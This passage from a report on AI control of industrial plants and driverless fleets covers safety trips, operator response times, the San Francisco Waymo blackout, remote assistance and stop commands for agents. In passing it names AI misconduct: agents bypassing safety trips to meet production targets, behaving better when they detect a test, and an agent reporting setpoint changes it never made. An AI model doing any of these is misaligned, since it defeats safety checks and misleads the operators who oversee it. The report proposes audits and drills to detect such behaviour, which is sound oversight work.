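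AI also makes wrongly set limits more dangerous, because companies often use it to save money by running equipment closer to those limits. An optimiser rewarded for storing energy at Taum Sauk would have filled the reservoir to the permitted level every night. But ordinary software could have raised an alarm there by comparing the power station's gauge with the reservoir's sensors while the pumps were off, since the two differed by more than four feet the day before the collapse.

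Shared sensors are a similar concern. Developers want to give a model as many readings as possible, which may include those from sensors that a trip relies on, as in the earlier chlorine example. The agencies also suggest that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. A learned detector might catch faults that a fixed limit misses, but if engineers train it on the same data as the controller, it could miss the same problems the controller does.

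Finally, AI makes it easier for operators to widen a system's authority without noticing. A utility could let an agent control another pump just by giving it a new credential. The "graduated autonomy" that ASD's ACSC and its partners describe is sensible if operators also revisit the safety analysis at each step, which Boeing did not do properly when it expanded MCAS's authority. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that adding AI to a plant "inevitably generates new failure states" and ask operators to include these in their safety procedures. If AI also updates the control logic, mistakes like the one that disabled a pump's backup protection at Taum Sauk could become more frequent unless someone tests every protection after each change.

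### How often protections work

These three cases give a biased picture, because investigators study accidents and hardly anyone writes about a protective trip that worked. Another pumped storage reservoir, Cabin Creek in Colorado, also overflowed from too much pumping, but its embankment held. Hendron and colleagues mention it only in passing.

Some industries do record when their protections work. American nuclear operators have to report every automatic reactor shutdown, and there were several thousand in the 1980s. The best-known failures happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, when two identical, poorly maintained breakers both failed to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. Staff discovered only afterwards that the same thing had happened three days earlier, when another manual shutdown had hidden the failure. Two failures in several thousand shutdowns is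 a very good record, but both happened because the two breakers shared the same weakness.

Norway's offshore safety regulator has collected results from operators' tests of safety equipment since 2002. Fire and gas detectors usually fail in less than 1 percent of tests, and some types of valve fail in a few percent. Regularly tested protections therefore seem to work nearly every time. This is only partly reassuring, because the probes at Taum Sauk would have passed the same kind of test.

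Emergency braking in cars prevents a smaller share of the accidents it is meant for. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022) that cars with pedestrian-detecting systems had about 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night. The road in Tempe had street lighting, so the system might have helped, but her result is another reason to think Volvo's 17 out of 20 is optimistic.

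These records support the hardware view's claim that a well-maintained protection is dependable. But none of them compares protections before and after AI took over a plant's controls, so they don't show whether people will keep a protection well maintained once an AI system is frequently setting it off.

### Audits and tests that would settle it

The most useful figure would be how long each protection is switched off. The single-channel interlock in the section on hardware failed about nine times in 1,000 demands. If staff also bypass it for five days a year, that adds about 14 failures per 1,000 demands (5 ÷ 365) and makes the interlock two and a half times as likely to fail when needed. The effect could be larger, because staff tend to bypass protections during unusual operations, when unsafe commands may also be more likely.

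Utilities could log every bypass, limit change and trip, and whether AI was in control at the time. An auditor could then compare a plant's logs from the year before it adopted AI with those from the year after, and with logs from similar plants that did not adopt it. Measuring how often protections fail would take much longer. By the rule for clean test records, showing that a protection fails less than once in 100 demands takes about 300 demands without a failure, or 300 years at a plant with one demand a year.

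The auditor should also test the whole protection physically. At Taum Sauk, that meant surveying the wall and comparing the height of the probes with the wall's lowest point. At a water plant, it could mean feeding the chlorine analyser a sample with too much chlorine and checking that the pump stops. Repeating such tests after every software change would catch errors like the one that disconnected the pump.

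To find shared weaknesses, engineers can inject a false reading into one sensor at a time on a test system and record which controls and protections respond wrongly. Holding a false angle reading for a minute in a simulator with the final version of MCAS would have shown that the system depended on one sensor and repeated its commands. Engineers should repeat the test after each update to an AI controller, because a new model may rely on different sensors.

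Researchers should also test agents in a simulated plant with a working bypass switch. They would give an agent a production target that a safety trip keeps interrupting, and count how often the agent bypasses the trip, raises its limit or asks a person to do either. They should run the same scenarios with human operators, since people also weaken protections, as they did by raising the probes at Taum Sauk. A low count would not prove that an agent can safely have access to the switch, because agents may behave better when they detect a test, but a high count would be a strong reason to deny all agents that access.

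## Whether people can step in fast enough

When a protection fails or someone has switched it off, the only remaining safeguard is often a human operator. How well that works depends on the operator's role. If the operator must approve a command before it takes effect, the command waits while they think. If they are watching an automatic system that they can interrupt, it keeps acting in the meantime. If they take over after the controller has failed, the equipment may drift uncontrolled towards its limit until they act.

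### Five seconds late

Suppose a fault makes the pressure in a pipe rise, and the pressure will reach its safe limit after 40 seconds. The alarm sounds at 10 seconds. The operator needs 20 seconds to understand the problem and another 15 to act:

10 + 20 + 15 = 45 seconds

The correction comes 5 seconds after the pressure has passed the limit.

An alarm at 5 seconds would let the operator finish exactly on time, but a more sensitive alarm also gives more false alarms, and staff learn to ignore it. Slowing the machine helps more. If a rate limit halves the speed at which the pressure rises, the alarm sounds at 20 seconds and the pressure reaches its limit at 80 seconds. The operator still needs 35 seconds to respond, and so finishes at 55 seconds, 25 seconds before the limit.

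These are single figures, but response times vary a great deal. A design that just works at the typical response time fails about half the time, so engineers need to know how long the slowest operators take. They would not rely on an operator to enforce a simple pressure limit, because an automatic trip can act in about a second. Operators' response time matters most where no trip can detect the danger.

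### What experiments measure

Doubts about whether people can monitor a machine and catch its failures are much older than AI. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed about 16 percent in the first half-hour and over a quarter after that. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, and takes away the daily practice they need to stay good at them. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues asked 24 people to catch the failures of an automatic engine monitor while they did other work in a flight simulation. Participants caught about 82 percent when the monitor's reliability varied, but only about 33 percent when it stayed constant, apparently because they stopped checking a monitor that performed consistently.

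Recent research on cars has focused on takeover time, usually measured from a request to take over to the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

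Many of the experiments behind these reassuring averages make takeover easy. In a driving simulator study at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory task while the car drove itself. The request to take over came when the car was seven seconds from a collision, so a driver with the average takeover time would have about four seconds left to avoid it. But each participant went through nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Someone who expects a request within the minute is better prepared than a supervisor who has seen none for months. A driver's first action also doesn't show that they have understood the situation. The operator in Tempe took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but she could have moved her hands quickly and still not known what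 was on the road.

Control rooms usually allow more time but present harder problems. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three failures. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field could make the repair. Participants whose screens ranked alarms by importance made fewer errors than those without ranking (p = 0.034; chance alone would produce so large a difference about three times in 100). In the two easier failures, ranking made no detectable difference to errors.

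This is weak evidence for alarm ranking, because Amazu and colleagues compared these two groups on about 30 measures, and chance alone would make one or two of them look significant. The result is also what one would expect if operators spend most of their time understanding the situation. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) suggests one reason this takes so long. In a test of a digital control room, the largest group of errors, six of 22, came from confusing similar items. Two of the display windows were labelled "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001". Renaming a window is much cheaper than training every operator to read faster.

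Alerts felt through touch might also help. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people monitoring ground vehicles and drones during rare hazards. Participants rated their own awareness higher with touch alerts, with or without visual ones, than with visual alerts alone, and the touch alerts did not add to their workload. But a person can feel well informed and still miss a hazard.

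Most measurements of lost manual skill come from other professions. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand well, but many had trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. If water plants are similar, operators will still know how to open a valve after five years of AI dosing, but may be much slower at working out the right dose when the river floods.

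### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In those cases a person approves the move before the car makes it, which seems to be the form of human control least exposed to time pressure.

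Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing with California's utilities regulator. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency filed it on behalf of itself and the police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Cars cross dark signals without notable problems | |
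| 2:20 p.m. | | A Waymo blocks traffic at the substation fire, and firefighters have to move it |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number | |
| 5:14 | | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 | | Crews leave for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one unit; at 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service | |
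| 6:00 to 8:00 | | The city receives the most reports of problems |

During the outage, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

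The confirmation system worked most of the time. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company also notes that some of the long stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. City officials acknowledge that they can't separate the cars' effect from the power cut's. But they identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and they think staff were too busy to record many others. In seven of the 42, cars blocked public transport.

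Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers had faced a similar problem in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. California's rule requiring companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds took effect only the following July.

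Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who helped write UL 4600, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. That is fair, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. However, Waymo had designed the cars to request confirmation. It introduced these requests out of caution during its early deployment and kept them as the fleet grew. The power cut then caused hundreds of cars to request confirmation from the same few people.

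Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests, and it can now mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer of them. It therefore addressed the shortage of human attention mainly by reducing the number of requests. This is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well on their own, as most of the 7,000 crossings suggest, but it also removes a human check at crossings where the cars handle them badly.

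Answering faster might not have cleared every street. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to move them in the right order. A worker who deals with one car at a time may not know that another car is in the way.

### Remote assistants and their delays

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can give 140 answers a minute. At one request per car per hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and the assistants are busy about a third of the time. If a blackout makes 800 of the cars request help every five minutes, requests rise to nearly 200 a minute, and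 at first the queue grows by almost 60 cars a minute.

These request rates are invented because the real ones are not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports on an inquiry into seven American companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their staff assist the cars. Only Waymo had assistants overseas. Half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Its specially trained emergency team works in the United States.

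The inquiry treats communication delay as a major risk. Signals take 150 milliseconds one way between Waymo's cars and its assistants in the United States, and 250 for its assistants overseas. May Mobility, another driverless car company, gave a worst case of 500. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.1 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds that a signal takes to reach the Philippines. This would matter if someone were steering the car remotely, which research suggests becomes dangerous at a delay of around 300 milliseconds. But Waymo's assistants only advise, often while the car is standing still, and an extra tenth of a second adds almost nothing when an ambulance is kept waiting for 40 minutes.

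Wrong answers from remote workers are a more serious problem. The Waymo that passed a school bus in January did so after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed, although all seven companies told the inquiry that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Neither the person nor the software caught the other's error, so the two should not count as independent safeguards. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) nonetheless grants that remote staff may be "an important redundancy mechanism" and asks the agency to investigate how companies use them.

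An experiment in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens as one person helps more cars. Twenty-three people with no experience of the job had two minutes in total to guide one to four simulated cars through road works. Workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. The cars also strayed about a quarter further from the middle of the lane and waited longer, and more of them did not get help in time.

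Participants missed the most requests when they had to draw the car's path with a mouse, and liked the system best when they could choose from paths it suggested. A better interface can therefore help the same staff answer more requests. But choosing from suggestions is closer to routine approval, and the experiment did not test whether participants would notice if every suggested path was dangerous.

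### Stopping an agent that has work queued

Interrupting an AI agent can be harder than stopping a car, because the agent may have started work that continues without it. Suppose an agent at a water utility has scheduled a higher chlorine dose for 2 a.m., asked a second agent to flush a main, and asked a contractor to close a valve. At 1 a.m. an operator notices that the plan is wrong and presses stop. If the button only ends the first agent's session, all three actions will still go ahead.

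Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* that a stop command in a telecoms network must cancel the agent's queued actions and any tasks it has delegated, and invalidate its credentials, and that the logs must record what happened. He makes the same case for waterworks in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. Tsipursky is a behavioural scientist and consultant, and these are opinion pieces without test results, but his requirements follow from how such agents work.

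He also recommends that credentials expire when a maintenance window closes and that delegated tasks inherit the same limits. Expiry cuts off access even if a stop message does not get through. A utility could go further and issue credentials that last five minutes unless the control system renews them. The agent would then lose access if the network failed, much as traffic lights start flashing when their conflict monitor loses power.

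Stopping the agent is not enough to make a waterworks safe. If the agent has closed one valve and was about to open another, freezing everything may leave a pump running against a closed valve. Each sequence of commands therefore needs a safe way to end early, and the programmable logic controller (PLC) should carry it out because it keeps running when the agent stops. Staff also need an override that bypasses all the software controlling the pump. Many pumps have a switch on the local panel marked "hand", "off" and "auto", and turning it to "hand" or "off" cuts off remote commands, including any already queued. The switch is very dependable, but someone has to be close enough to reach it.

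Tsipursky proposes a drill in which an employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, withdraws permission halfway through, and then checks independently that nothing further happened. A green light on a dashboard isn't enough proof, and neither is the agent's own report, since Joo and Kim's agent reported setpoint changes it had never made.

### An agent that decides whether to restart a process

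Some researchers want AI to interrupt a process because people are too slow. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend an emulated industrial network with three supervisory computers and two PLCs that each control a water tank. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic and chooses whether to do nothing, reset one of the three computers, restart one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its address and passwords, which locks the intruder out but can interrupt the process.

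The agent learned to keep its total penalty low. It received 10 penalty points for each tank process the intruder controlled during a 30-second period, and 3 for each process it restarted. If only the current period counted, a restart would be worthwhile once the chance that the intruder controlled the process exceeded 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent. In simulation, Le and Stadler's best agent did better than a simple rule of this kind. On the emulated network, its penalties came close to those of an agent that could see everything the intruder did.

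But the agent loses 3 points for a restart whether the tank is half full or about to overflow, and whether the town is asleep or fighting a fire. It cannot tell these situations apart because it sees network traffic but not water levels. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, and plan to include it in tests on industrial equipment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, adds that the best agent relies on a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real defender would not have.

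A person could supply the missing context, but probably not in time. The operator in the earlier example needed 35 seconds after the alarm, and this agent makes a new decision every 30 seconds. A PLC can normally keep running a tank while an operator's screen reboots, so one compromise would be to let the agent reset the supervisory computers on its own but require approval before it restarts the tank process. Waiting for approval might give the intruder another minute or two, which is acceptable for a large tank that takes an hour to fill but not for a process that becomes dangerous in 40 seconds.

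### What people notice

The best argument for human control is that people notice things the installed sensors don't measure, which has little to do with speed. An operator on a round may smell chlorine, hear a bearing grinding, or see dead fish at the river intake. A dosing model receives none of this information unless somebody has installed an instrument for it. Amazu and colleagues point out that plants usually leave recovery from alarms to people because the causes are too varied for the response to be automated. At Taum Sauk, staff rather than instruments discovered that the water was too high.

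But they kept the reservoir in service, and it collapsed 11 weeks later, on a night when nobody was on site. Warning signs help only if someone is there to see them and acts on them. A utility that uses AI to replace its last night-shift operator will have nobody on site at night to see them, even if a remote supervisor can still press stop.

This argument therefore supports keeping people at the plant, with time to look around and the authority to shut things down, but not relying on them to protect against a fault that develops in 40 seconds.

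### Staffing and drill data

Utilities and fleet operators could measure how well people do all three jobs. To test approval, a utility could mix a few deliberately wrong recommendations into the real ones, block the wrong ones from reaching the equipment, and count how many the operators accept. Airport security services already test their screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

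Where people are meant to watch the AI and interrupt it, the useful figure is the time from alarm to correct action in unannounced drills, including some at night. Utilities should publish the slowest 5 percent of these times as well as the average. By the rule for clean test records, 300 drills without a late response would show that fewer than one response in 100 is late. A plant with five crews that each drill once a month would need five years to run that many drills. Forty-three plants like K-water's, drilling at the same rate and pooling their results, would need about six weeks.

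Finding out whether crews keep the skill to take over from the AI requires testing them over time. Each crew could run the plant's simulator by hand before the utility installs the AI and every six months afterwards, on scenarios that include a flood and a failed analyser. If crews get slower, the utility could schedule regular days of manual operation and see whether that reverses the decline.

Fleet operators would have to publish hourly figures for how many requests their cars make, how many staff are on duty, and how long the slowest answers take. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give its ratio of staff to cars when San Francisco's supervisors asked for it in March 2026. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises with public agencies both on paper and on the road. A useful exercise would have a quarter of the fleet request help within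 the same ten minutes while dispatchers call the hotline, and would record how long the last car and the last caller wait.
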